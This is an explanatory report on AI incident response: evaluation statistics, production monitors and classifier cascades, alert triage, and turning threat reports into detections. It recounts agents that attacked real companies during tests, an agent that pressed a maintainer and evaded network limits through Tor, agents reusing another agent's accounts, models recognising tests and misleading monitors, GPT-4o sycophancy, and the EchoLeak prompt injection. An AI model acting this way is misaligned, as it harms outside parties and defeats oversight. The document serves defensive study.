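Trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate, as clean replays do. After 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The bound is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean trials. It covers only the failures that the suite tests for. Anthropic, writing about research on automated alignment work, notes that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to exist.

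On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the evaluation and A/B test results and launched the update.

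OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a harm to one in 100,000 of them could have affected up to 5,000 people.

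No result was outside its tolerance. The A/B test was misleading because people tend to like agreeable answers, so the model's sycophancy registered as an improvement. A bigger test group would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Testing the changes separately didn't help either, because each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

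OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. Taken literally, that would let any tester's unease stop a release. It would be more workable for the tester to name the behaviour and the team to write a small test for it, with the release waiting for the result. If anyone had been measuring it, a change that users noticed within two days would probably have shown up in a few hundred conversations.

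Anthropic's trouble a few months later was different, in that its suite measured roughly the right thing but too coarsely. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure faults degraded Claude's answers in August and early September:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
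- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- A change to how Claude selects words, also deployed in late August, exposed a latent bug in a compiler (the software that translates a program for a particular chip).

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed fixes between 2 and 12 September, and the routing fix reached the last platform on 18 September. According to the postmortem, the problem was hard to detect because Anthropic relied on "noisy evaluations", Claude could recover from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading the affected conversations.

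The first fault was hard to see. Suppose a test has a normal failure rate of 1% and every misrouted request fails it. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then raises the overall rate to 1.8%. This is the same rise as in the worked example, and a run of 1,000 prompts catches it about a third of the time. In practice, the misrouted requests probably didn't all fail. If 10% of them failed, the overall rate would rise by only 0.07 points, and the team would need more than 450,000 prompts per version for the difference to reach 3.4 standard errors.

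But if the team compared groups of servers instead of versions, the degraded answers would all be in one group. Telling a 10% failure rate from a 1% rate with the same confidence takes only about 150 prompts per group. The team can only make this comparison if the test prompts go through the real production system. Anthropic said after the incident that it would run quality evaluations there continuously.

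The same fault shows why measurements of exposure should include a count of affected users. The fault never misrouted more than 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at a time, but about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a far worse experience than average.

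Under the definition used here, whether any of this was an AI incident depends on whether the organisation had set a limit on how poor the output may get. Nobody attacked the system, and the postmortem reports no dangerous content, but Anthropic treated it as a service incident. *Model output quality* (2025), a page on Anthropic's public status site, lists it as resolved on 17 September. Most teams will find it easier to write a limit on output quality into the runbook beforehand than to argue about it afterwards.

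A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints to three product changes, and again the company's evaluations did not initially reproduce the problem. The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for the speed. No test had failed, but Anthropic had tolerated a larger drop in intelligence than its users would, and it reversed the change on 7 April. The second change contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews and several kinds of automated test did not catch it.

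The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic released on 16 April after several weeks of testing showed no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they reverted the instruction on 20 April. The postmortem does not give a sample size, and a broad set of evaluations will often produce one bad result by chance. But the drop appeared on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Reverting one line of a prompt also takes very little work, so there was no reason to wait for stronger evidence.

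### When the run itself is the incident

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can take actions during a test as well as produce text. If the agent reaches real systems or people, the run is an incident regardless of the evaluation score.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 runs. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search and had identified three incidents, in six runs, by the second. On 27 July it notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and tried to notify the three organisations whose systems the models had entered, but it had not yet reached one of the three.

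Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a piece of data hidden on another machine. In all six, the machines were online although the prompt said they were not. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published the malicious PyPI package that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

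The earliest of these runs dated from April, about three months before anyone found them. Anthropic acknowledged in its August post that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 96% chance of containing none of them.

The July search was incomplete too, because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set that also had internet access. In August, while assembling records for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, first filtering for signs of internet access and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that passed. According to Anthropic, this search found the four known incidents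 again and no others as severe. Finding all four is reassuring, but it is statistically consistent with a search that finds only half of such incidents, and the people who designed the search already knew what the four looked like.

In September Anthropic also revised its explanation, withdrawing its July view that the failure was mainly operational. That view had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic's engineers had since restarted the runs from intermediate points and changed the evidence the model saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the signs of a real target grew clearer, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model had stopped in its original run, which was a source of optimism in July, but it kept attacking in most of its restarts, so the original result had been luck. A runbook should therefore let responders record a provisional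 cause in the first week, but not close the incident on that basis.

An alert led AISI to discover the incident in which an agent pressed a maintainer to accept harmful code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the code it had submitted. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

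The response was quick, but the activity had started on 25 July. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The alert might not have come at all if the agent had not used Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub, which hosts the project.

The overall figure of 10 runs in 122 combines very different rates across models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models took none in 44 runs. Standard errors also mean little here because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

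AISI names several contributing causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them not to use the open internet against outsiders. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as the models improved. An approval for risky test conditions should therefore expire when a new model is introduced.

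Both organisations have since changed how they run such tests. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox (the isolated test environment) is sealed, to confirm that the task is solvable, and to watch the run live. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false. For its own tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Eurasia Review reports that AISI had described extra network isolation and real-time monitoring by 1 October.

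Bad behaviour that these monitors flag is a finding about the model, rather than an incident or a near-miss, if it stayed inside the approved environment. The finding goes back to the release gate.

### Models that recognise tests

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere, which may not hold if the model can tell the two apart. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment.

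In the July incidents, models that described their surroundings as a simulation took plainly unacceptable actions on a real network. This suggests that a model may behave worse when it thinks its surroundings are simulated, whereas the usual worry is that it behaves better when it recognises a test, which makes a clean result look safer than it is.

This makes follow-up tests difficult to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The 30% figure may therefore overstate how often they would act this way on a real network, but it may also be a fair estimate, because Mythos 5 had earlier said its environment was simulated when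 it was not. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results generalise, and it concedes that its testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Teams can at least record how often the model mentions being tested, and report those runs separately. If a model completes 1,000 runs without a failure but says in 400 of them that this looks like a test, only the other 600 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't mention a test. With 600 runs instead of 1,000, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. Even that is optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

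Reading the model's reasoning does not solve this problem, whether a person or a program reads it. When Anthropic ran its new offline monitors over the incident transcripts, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's claims that nothing was real also misled them.

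## What do production monitors detect, and how is an alert judged real?

What a production monitor can detect depends mainly on the data it reads. A check on network traffic might have caught the Mythos 5 case, because a connection to a real company looks the same whatever the model writes about it. The table lists the six usual data sources, with rough delays that vary between products.

| What the monitor reads | What it detects | Delay | Main cost | Typical miss |
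|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Requests for dangerous help, harmful answers, leaked personal data | Under a second to minutes | Computing on every exchange | An answer that is harmful only in a context the monitor can't see |
| Reasoning text | A plan to go outside the task | Seconds to hours | A second model that reads long transcripts | A plan the model never writes down |
| Tool calls and actions | Deleted data, unapproved connections, endless loops | Milliseconds to minutes | Writing and updating rules for each agent | A permitted action that serves the wrong purpose |
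| Account patterns over time | Misuse campaigns, stolen accounts | Days to weeks | Stored records and analysts' time | Misuse spread over many accounts or providers |
| Quality measures | Falling accuracy, faults after a release | Hours to days | Test traffic and marking | A severe fault that affects few users |
| Volumes of user reports | Faults nobody thought to look for | Hours to weeks | Staff to read and sort reports | Harm to people who don't know that an AI was involved |

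Monitors of inputs and outputs are usually classifiers, models that sort text into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's first version, aimed mainly at requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, checked prompts and answers separately. Some answers look harmful only when read alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that checks both together and keeps checking the answer while the model writes it.

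A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can raise an alert before the agent acts, if the agent writes out its plan first. Google DeepMind monitors its models' visible reasoning today, but expects this to become insufficient as models learn to recognise oversight or to reason without visible text (Shah and Flynn, 2026, *Securing the future of AI agents*). It would then have to analyse the models' behaviour and possibly their internal workings.

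Action monitors come in two forms, which *Cadence* (2026) compares for coding agents. LivePlan, a rule-based tool, assigns each action to a phase of a predefined workflow, so it can detect when an agent skips a phase, stalls or loops. Such rules catch only misbehaviour that someone has described in advance. Wink instead has a language model read the raw record at intervals. It covers more kinds of misbehaviour and needs no rewriting for each new agent, but every inspection takes time and computing power.

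Account patterns matter because a single request is often ambiguous. A security trainer may ask for one fake bank email, but probably wouldn't make forty such requests in a week from the same account, each naming a different bank. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) assigns a designation to each actor observed abusing the company's models, and covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

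User reports are easy to count, but the total can hide a fault. Suppose a product receives 40 complaints on a normal day. If complaints arrive independently, the daily total has a standard deviation of about √40 ≈ 6.3, so a team that wants few false alarms might investigate at 60. A fault that harms 1,000 people a day, of whom one in 100 complains, raises the total only to 50, so nobody investigates. But if staff sort complaints by subject, and this subject normally gets two a day, they will notice a rise to twelve. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also recommends matching each report with the agent's record of steps, because many failures are visible in that record but not in the final output.

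### Blocking in real time or reviewing afterwards

A monitor can block an exchange or action before it goes through, or raise an alert for someone to review later. According to Shah and Flynn, DeepMind chooses between the two based on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. The company considers it enough to review transcripts with a delay and repair any damage quickly when actions are low-risk and reversible, but it wants the monitor to block especially dangerous actions, such as a major cyberattack, before they go through.

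The technical report behind the post, *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), turns this into four levels of detection, which rise with a model's ability to evade monitoring, and three levels of prevention and response, which rise with its ability to carry out an attack. The less demanding measures, for current models, include delayed alerts and monitoring of reasoning. Real-time control over access and monitoring of the model's internal activations are for more capable future models.

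Delayed review lets damage spread. *Cadence* criticizes Wink for this because Wink lets the agent continue while the inspecting model reads, and a serious error can become unrecoverable before the inspection ends. A nightly review would have come far too late in March 2026, when an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*).

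Companies can't count on the person using the agent to notice a problem. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work and mostly checked the results afterwards. The study suggests this was because they gave agents small, simple tasks. Checking afterwards is reasonable for code that nobody has deployed yet, but it can't stop an agent from sending money or deleting files.

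The agent can pause before such actions until a person approves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an approval step is useful only where the person can still change the outcome. If deployment makes an action irreversible, a check after deployment can only document the result.

### Ten million conversations a day

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are real incidents. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the incidents and about 10,000 of the harmless conversations, so the precision is

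90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

At 15 minutes each, reading every alert would take more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts. The monitor isn't especially bad, but only one conversation in 100,000 is an incident.

The usual solution is a cascade. A cheap monitor screens everything, a stronger model reads what the first one flags, and people read what remains. Suppose the second stage has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It keeps 81 of the 90 real incidents and about 100 of the 10,000 false alerts:

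81 / (81 + 100) ≈ 45%.

Six people can read 181 alerts in a day. In exchange, the company misses 19 incidents a day instead of 10.

The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so a first-stage flag on a harmless conversation doesn't change the chance of a second-stage flag. This is seldom true. The first stage flags a nurse's question about fatal doses because it resembles a dangerous question, and the second stage may flag it for the same reason. A false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of the rate on these 10,000 conversations, which are the harmless ones hardest to distinguish from dangerous ones.

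| Share of first-stage false alerts that the second stage also flags | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |

Every row is consistent with a second stage with an overall false-positive rate of 1%. Such a stage would flag 100,000 of all harmless conversations, which could include all 10,000 that the first stage flagged. A team should therefore measure the second stage on conversations that the first stage has flagged, not on a random sample.

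Shared misses, by contrast, help a cascade. If both stages miss the same 10 incidents, the second stage keeps everything the first caught, and the company finds 90 incidents instead of the 81 it would find if the misses were independent. But shared misses hurt when two monitors work side by side and either can raise an alert. Two monitors with 90% recall would together catch 99 of the 100 incidents if their misses were independent, but only 90 if they missed the same ones.

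Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, with two external classifiers that read the text. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of the stronger external classifier than the two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier caught more attacks than either alone, which is a good reason to build the two stages differently. However, the comparison used attacks, so it doesn't show whether the probe and the external classifier also disagree about harmless conversations, which determines the precision.

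The same arithmetic helps decide when to block. If the company blocked everything the first stage flags, it would interrupt about 111 harmless conversations for each real incident it stopped. That rate is acceptable for stopping help with a biological weapon, but not for stopping a rude answer. If the company blocked only conversations that the second stage also flags, and the two stages' errors were independent, it would interrupt 1.2 harmless conversations for each real incident.

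### What laboratories have published

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its first-generation classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

The new system is a cascade with a probe as its first stage. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and that the full cascade flagged 0.05%. On 10 million conversations a day, those rates would produce about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. Anthropic estimates that running the system on Claude Opus 4 traffic would take roughly 1% more compute.

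Most of the saving comes from the first stage. An earlier version of the cascade used a separate model for screening, about a third as expensive as the second-stage model. It read everything and passed on about 10%, so screening accounted for

(1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1) ≈ 77%

of the total cost. The probe reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. For Gemma 3, Google's open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

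The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is less impressive than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own implementation of the older design with a recalibrated threshold, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that baseline is about a third, and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any correct refusals, because it is a share of all queries.

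These results also don't measure recall on live traffic, meaning the share of real misuse the system catches, because the attempts came from testers paid to attack it. The testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the two were equally strong and the attempts independent, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Pooling the final system with the two intermediate designs (8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts) lowers that to about 4%, so the newer designs are probably harder to get past.

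DeepMind has run a prototype monitor on a million coding-agent tasks. It reviews the agents' records afterward and escalates findings to people. Shah and Flynn report that most flagged events did not come from adversarial intent. The agents had often misread the request or been overeager to achieve the user's goal. The work also helped DeepMind build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, which lets it respond to problems such as accidental data deletion.

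These flags aren't necessarily false positives, because deleting a customer's files could be a control incident under the US agencies' definition even if the agent did it out of overeagerness. DeepMind measures coverage (the share of traffic it monitors), recall and time to response, but its announcement gives no figures for these, so outsiders can't judge how well the prototype works.

Even an accurate monitor misses incidents in systems it doesn't cover. Anthropic ran the models in its July incidents without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses against misuse. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It has also added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

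The largest documented gap involved contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Claude with a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so anyone who looked at the alert queue would have seen nothing unusual. A runbook should treat an unexpected drop in alerts as a warning sign, and the team should count how many conversations each monitor scans as well as how many it flags.

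Public policies are little evidence of how common such gaps are. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six explicitly described output monitoring, and the other five were ambiguous or gave no operational detail, though those developers may monitor outputs better than their documents suggest.

### Estimating what a monitor misses

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends estimating false alarms by having people judge the flagged cases, and misses by having them read a sample of unflagged ones. Misses are much harder to estimate. In the worked example, the cascade misses 19 incidents in about 10 million conversations. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations has a 98% chance of containing none of them. The team would have to read about 1.6 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

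Sampling is more efficient where the monitor is likely to fail, such as among conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose that group has 100,000 conversations and contains 10 of the 19 missed incidents. A random sample of 10,000 from the group should turn up about one incident, which the team multiplies by ten to estimate the group's total. Applying the sample's rate to all conversations would greatly exaggerate how often the monitor fails. The other nine incidents scored too low to be in this group, so finding them takes user reports or deliberate tests. A team can also run its monitors over the records of a known incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

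### Triage of an alert

Suppose a monitor raises an alert that the company's assistant has emailed a customer file to an outside address. The person on duty takes five steps. If harm may be continuing, containment comes first.

1. Confirm the record. The mail server's log shows whether the message left. Check that the alert came from the live system and isn't a duplicate or a test. Save the transcript, and note the versions of the model, the system prompt and the monitor.
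2. Read the surrounding context. This includes what the user asked for, what the assistant read before it acted and what happened next. The address may belong to the customer's accountant, and the user may have asked for exactly this email.
3. Search for similar sessions, using the same address, sequence of tool calls or source document. Thirty sessions from one account suggest misuse. Thirty from unrelated accounts suggest planted text or a fault in the system.
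4. Check for a recent release. A new model, prompt or tool could explain the behaviour, and a change to the monitor could explain the alert. If alerts tripled in the hour after somebody lowered the threshold, the assistant may be behaving as it did last week.
5. Decide on containment, and record the reason even when the decision is to do nothing.

After two stages with independent errors, the odds that an alert is real are 81 to 100. Suppose that in the third step, responders find similar sessions for 60% of real incidents and 5% of false alerts. If they find some, the odds are multiplied by 0.60/0.05 = 12, giving 972 to 100, or a 91% probability. If they find none, the odds are multiplied by 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42, giving 34 to 100, or a 25% probability. That is still far too high to close an alert about leaking customer files.

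It is also high enough to justify a form of containment that causes little disruption. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists several: disabling a tool, returning to an earlier model, restricting high-risk features, limiting the rate of requests and requiring human approval. Here, responders could hold the assistant's outgoing emails for an hour while they read the transcript. Shutting down the whole assistant would require stronger evidence or a more serious harm.

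The framework suggests ranking alerts by severity, how far the harm could spread, regulatory exposure and effect on customers. In its sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out and the legal team is consulted. The runbook should state that the engineer may act before the legal team replies. Otherwise, a leak that starts on a Friday night could continue until Monday.

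### Privacy limits on logs

Nearly every step of triage needs a record, and the most useful record is a full copy of what people typed. Keeping that copy for investigators also exposes it to anyone who steals the logs and to staff with no good reason to read it.

Removing names from data does not fully protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. They treat how to balance privacy against complete records as an open problem.

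A company can keep flagged conversations longer than the rest. In the worked example, the first stage flags about 3.7 million conversations a year out of 3.65 billion. But if the company deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, it also deletes the incidents its monitor missed. A 30-day limit on test records would have destroyed the evidence of Anthropic's January and April incidents before anyone looked for it.

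The company could also keep the text of each session for 30 days and its metadata (the time, account, model version, tools and destination addresses) for a year. Responders could still search for similar sessions after the text is deleted, but they couldn't read what the user had asked for. The metadata is still personal data, since a list of the addresses someone writes to can be revealing.

A company can also keep the text but restrict who reads it, such as to named investigators with an open case, and log each time they do. When privacy controls kept Anthropic's engineers from reading the conversations affected by its 2025 faults, the company could have asked customers who complained to share theirs. Software can also read the text before staff do. After discovering the contractor gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the messages that people had sent, according to The Next Web. This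 was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. Having a model read them reduces how much staff see, but it doesn't reduce the risk of theft.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that the log format should include privacy rules from the start, covering what the log records, who has access and for how long. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call of a bank's agents would be impractically expensive, so they advise monitoring an agent that checks loan applications more heavily than one that summarises meetings.

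They also point to conventional network monitoring, which controls costs by recording, for example, one packet in 1,000. Sampling works well enough for measuring traffic but badly for catching rare events. If the company in the worked example kept one conversation in 1,000, it would have a 90% chance of keeping none of the day's 100 incidents. Varying the detail by risk is the better way to save money, because the company can keep complete records for the few agents that could do serious harm.

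How long a company keeps data also determines how far back it can investigate. If it deletes text after 30 days and learns of a new attack technique in June, it can't read the April conversations in which somebody may have used it.

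## How does a report of a new attack technique become a detection?

By the time a company hears of a new attack technique, somebody has usually used it or shown that it works. The company needs to know whether its own systems are exposed, whether anyone has already used the technique against them, and how to detect the next attempt. It can rarely learn this from a published report, because the people who wrote the report haven't seen the company's systems or logs.

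### Where the intelligence comes from

| Source | What it supplies | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own misuse investigations | Full transcripts, linked accounts, network details | High for what happened on its own service; no view of activity elsewhere |
| Other laboratories' threat reports | Cases, attackers' behaviour, sometimes addresses and file hashes | First-hand, but the laboratory chooses the cases and outsiders can seldom check them |
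| Vulnerability notices | The affected product, a severity score, whether a fix exists | High on whether the flaw exists; weak on whether anyone has used it |
| Research papers | A technique, with test results | Often reproducible, but the researchers' set-up may differ from a live system |
| Government and industry sharing groups | Warnings and details that may not be public | Depends on the member that supplied them |
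| MITRE ATLAS | Standard names and descriptions for attacks on AI systems | Good for finding gaps in coverage; no guide to what attackers are doing this month |

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains two catalogues of attack techniques. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, while ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. The Coalition for Secure AI lists ATLAS techniques for five common AI system designs, from a basic chatbot to an agent that retrieves documents. A team can check the list for its own design and mark the techniques that none of its monitors would detect.

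A firm's own investigations give the best evidence, but attackers often use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports on a China-linked espionage group that switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Each provider may see only a few of such an attacker's requests, and those may look harmless.

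Transcripts also contain the attackers' own claims, which may be false. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation whose operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their successes. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, OpenAI couldn't corroborate all the successes they claimed. The operators had even asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for but had no part in. OpenAI therefore had much stronger evidence of what the operators wrote than of what they had achieved.

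### Indicators and behaviour

An indicator is a specific item that an attacker used, such as an account, an internet address, a file's hash or the exact text of a prompt. A description of behaviour sets out what the attacker did and in what order.

Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* gives an example of both indicators and behaviour from Google's November 2026 threat report. A North Korean group attacking cryptocurrency platforms changed a settings file so that starting Claude Code also downloaded a backdoor. It also gave some of its access tokens names that referred to Microsoft Copilot. The token names and the backdoor's hash are indicators. The behaviour is a change to a coding tool's settings that makes the tool download a program when it next starts. The group can rename its tokens in seconds, but it has to find another way to install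 the backdoor to avoid a rule that detects the behaviour.

Exact prompts are the least durable indicators, because a rule that matches one wording misses the others. If a planted text has ten phrases and each can be worded in five equivalent ways, the text has 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) possible versions, and an attacker can have a language model write them.

Malware now takes less effort to change, which is a good reason not to rely on hashes alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. This is one well-resourced group, and Anthropic says only that attackers can "at least in theory" outpace new detections this way.

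Indicators remain very useful for searching old logs, because attackers who change their methods after reading a report can't change what a company has already logged. Exact matches also produce few false alarms. A team should therefore search old logs for both the indicators and the behaviour, and rely mainly on the behaviour to catch future attempts.

Choosing which behaviour to watch for is harder. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to ATT&CK techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, the actor with the maximum score,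 used 30, but several low-risk accounts used more.

The best single marker was lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 actors who used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. However, Anthropic's own score includes an attack's actual or potential impact, so activity deep inside a victim's network would tend to raise it anyway. All 832 accounts were malicious, so the study can't show how many legitimate security testers ask for the same help, and a monitor's false-positive rate depends on that.

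### The path, step by step

The company should make one person responsible for incoming reports and set a time limit for the first two steps. Containment can start at any point if the danger is serious enough.

1. Record the claim and its source. Separate what the reporter observed from what they inferred, and note the date, product and version. Ten news articles about one blog post count as one source. If the report shows that attackers have reached the company's own data, accounts or credentials, open an incident immediately.
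2. Judge whether the technique applies. Compare the conditions the attack needs with the system's design, instead of looking for the product's name in the report. Write down the reason for any "no", because a later change to the system may make it wrong. If the system meets every condition and attackers are already using the technique, open a provisional incident without waiting for a test.
3. Reproduce the attack safely, on an isolated copy with invented data and a destination that the team controls. As with any replay, one failed attempt is weak evidence of safety. A success in the isolated copy proves a weakness, and the team handles it like a red-team finding. If the test reaches real data or an outsider's system, the test itself is an incident.
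4. Search past logs, starting from the earliest date on which the attack could have worked. A successful use is an incident, and an attempt that a safeguard blocked is a near-miss.
5. Add a monitor rule. Before turning it on, run it over the reproduction, which it should flag, and over a few days of ordinary traffic to count the false alarms. Once the rule is live, an alert that triage confirms opens an incident.
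6. Add an evaluation case with many wordings of the attack, so that a later update can't reopen the weakness unnoticed. A failure on a release candidate blocks the release. A failure on the live version is a signal of a possible incident, and the team should repeat the log search.
7. Set an expiry or review date. An internet address might expire after a month, because its next user may be innocent. A behavioural rule needs a review every few months and after any change to the system. If the review finds that the rule had stopped working, search the logs for that period. Any successful use in it opens an incident.

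The log search is the step most likely to give false reassurance. If the search detects each of N attacks independently with probability r, it misses all of them with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, the same calculation as for replays.

If the logs contain two attacks, a behavioural search that recognises 80% of attacks has only a 4% chance of missing both. An exact-text search that recognises 10% would need 29 attacks in the logs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, so even if it finds nothing, there could still have been more than two dozen. In practice, one attacker may reuse the same wording every time, in which case the exact-text search will find either all of that attacker's attempts or none.

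The behavioural search is better but takes more work. The company with 10 million conversations a day has 300 million in its 30-day logs. If the search flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, it returns 3,000 of them, which take 750 hours to read at 15 minutes each. The team can cut this time by searching only conversations in which the assistant read outside material and then contacted an unfamiliar address.

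### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email, it could follow the instructions, collect other internal data and include it in a request the outsider could see. The flaw was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open a link or do anything else.

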